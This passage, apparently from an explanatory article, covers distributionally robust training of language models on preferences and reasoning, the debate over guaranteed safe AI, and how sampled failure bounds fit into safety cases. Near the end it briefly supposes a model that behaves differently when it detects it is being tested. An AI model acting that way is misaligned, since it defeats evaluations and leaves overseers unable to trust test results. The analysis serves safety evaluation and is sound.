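Researchers have also used DRO to train language models, usually on human preferences. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each data point is a prompt with two responses and a label showing which one people preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, compared with a reference model. The robust version minimises the highest average loss over a set of preference distributions, since future users may prefer different things.

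*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses Wasserstein and KL balls. The Wasserstein version adds Gao's gradient penalty to the loss, and the KL version gives more weight to high-loss comparisons. On an instruction-following test, the KL version raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 0.55 to 0.74, and the Wasserstein version raised it to 0.62. On an eight-billion-parameter model, the KL version raised a mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.24 but lowered a reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.34.

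They do prove a bound, but it concerns the parameters. For a simplified model that scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, it limits how far the robust parameters fitted to n comparisons lie from those they would get with unlimited data:

squared distance ≤ √(8K² ln(2/η) / (γ²λ²n)).

K and γ depend on the size of the parameters and a training constant β. λ measures how much the features of the two responses differ in the direction where they differ least. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so with d features λ is at most 4/d, which makes this bound depend on the dimension too. For 100 features, a million comparisons, β = 0.1 and parameter vectors of length at most 1, the bound on the distance is at least 7.2. Any two such parameter vectors are at most 2 apart, so the bound rules nothing out.

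The sketched proof also applies Hoeffding's inequality to parameters chosen from the same data, which requires an allowance for that choice. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) includes such an allowance, proportional to √(d/n), in a similar theorem for the same simplified models. Its ambiguity set has separate radii for the mix of user groups, the prompts within each group and the preference labels. For the label radius, if the model favours the preferred response by a margin of m, reversing a share s of the labels raises the average loss by sm, so a share of 0.05 and a margin of 2 add 0.10. This theorem, too, concerns convergence of the parameters and does not limit failures in deployment.

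Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, train language models on mathematics problems. They group the problems by how often the model currently solves them and give more weight to groups with a high loss. Across three model sizes, this raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by an average of 10.6 per cent relative to standard training. They guarantee that the adaptive weighting performs nearly as well as the best fixed weighting would have, but the guarantee does not cover problems outside the training groups.

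These methods can improve a model without certifying it. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that preference labels can be systematically wrong, and that the distance used to define the ball may not match what people consider similar. A developer who wants a certificate can train with DRO and then count failures on fresh prompts, as with any other model.

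### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want developers of high-stakes AI to provide quantitative guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm. A distributional certificate has the same form, with the ambiguity set as the world model.

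Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so its conclusions hold in the physical world only to the extent that the symbols match it. He doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats in enough detail or measure the world accurately enough to apply such a model. Nora Ammann, who helped develop the framework, defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), arguing in part that a guarantee for a limited task does not require a model of the whole world.

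This defence works best when engineers can check the physical limits on inputs, as with hospital scanners or a power grid. For a public chatbot, the world model would have to include what users will ask and how they will use the answers.

The sampling methods don't need a full world model, but they depend on the judge that decides whether a response is harmful. The power-grid paper warns that a certificate based on an easier-to-compute substitute for the real quantity "inherits the surrogate's blind spots". If the judge doesn't recognise a new kind of weapon instruction, having it judge a million more responses won't correct the error.

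### A failure bound inside a safety case

Schwarzer and Niekum describe a safety case as a structured argument, often based on evaluations, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. A failure bound can be one step in such an argument, and an example shows which other steps the argument needs.

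Suppose a developer runs three million independent trials and the judge flags no failure. The rate of flagged failures under P is then at most one in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. If the judge detects at least 90 per cent of failures, the true rate is at most 1.1 in a million. If no prompt is more than 100 times as likely in deployment as under P, the rate under Q is at most 1.1 in 10,000. At ten million uses a day, that is up to 1,100 failures a day.

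That may be acceptable for an occasional rude answer, but not for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people. In that case, the developer would need either far stronger evidence or safeguards that limit the harm after a failure. More trials would lower the first number, but they would not support the other two assumptions. The developer has to estimate the detection rate from known failures, which may be easier to recognise than new ones. The ratio of 100 depends on knowledge of future users, and an attacker who sends the same successful prompt all day can exceed it by any factor.

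The argument also fails if the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently when tested. The trials then measure only its behaviour under test conditions, and running more of them does not solve the problem. To rule this out, the developer has to make the test prompts indistinguishable from real ones or draw the trials from actual use.

Drawing the trials from a limited release would also remove the need for the ratio of 100, but only for the period of that release. The bound would not cover new attacks that users find afterwards.
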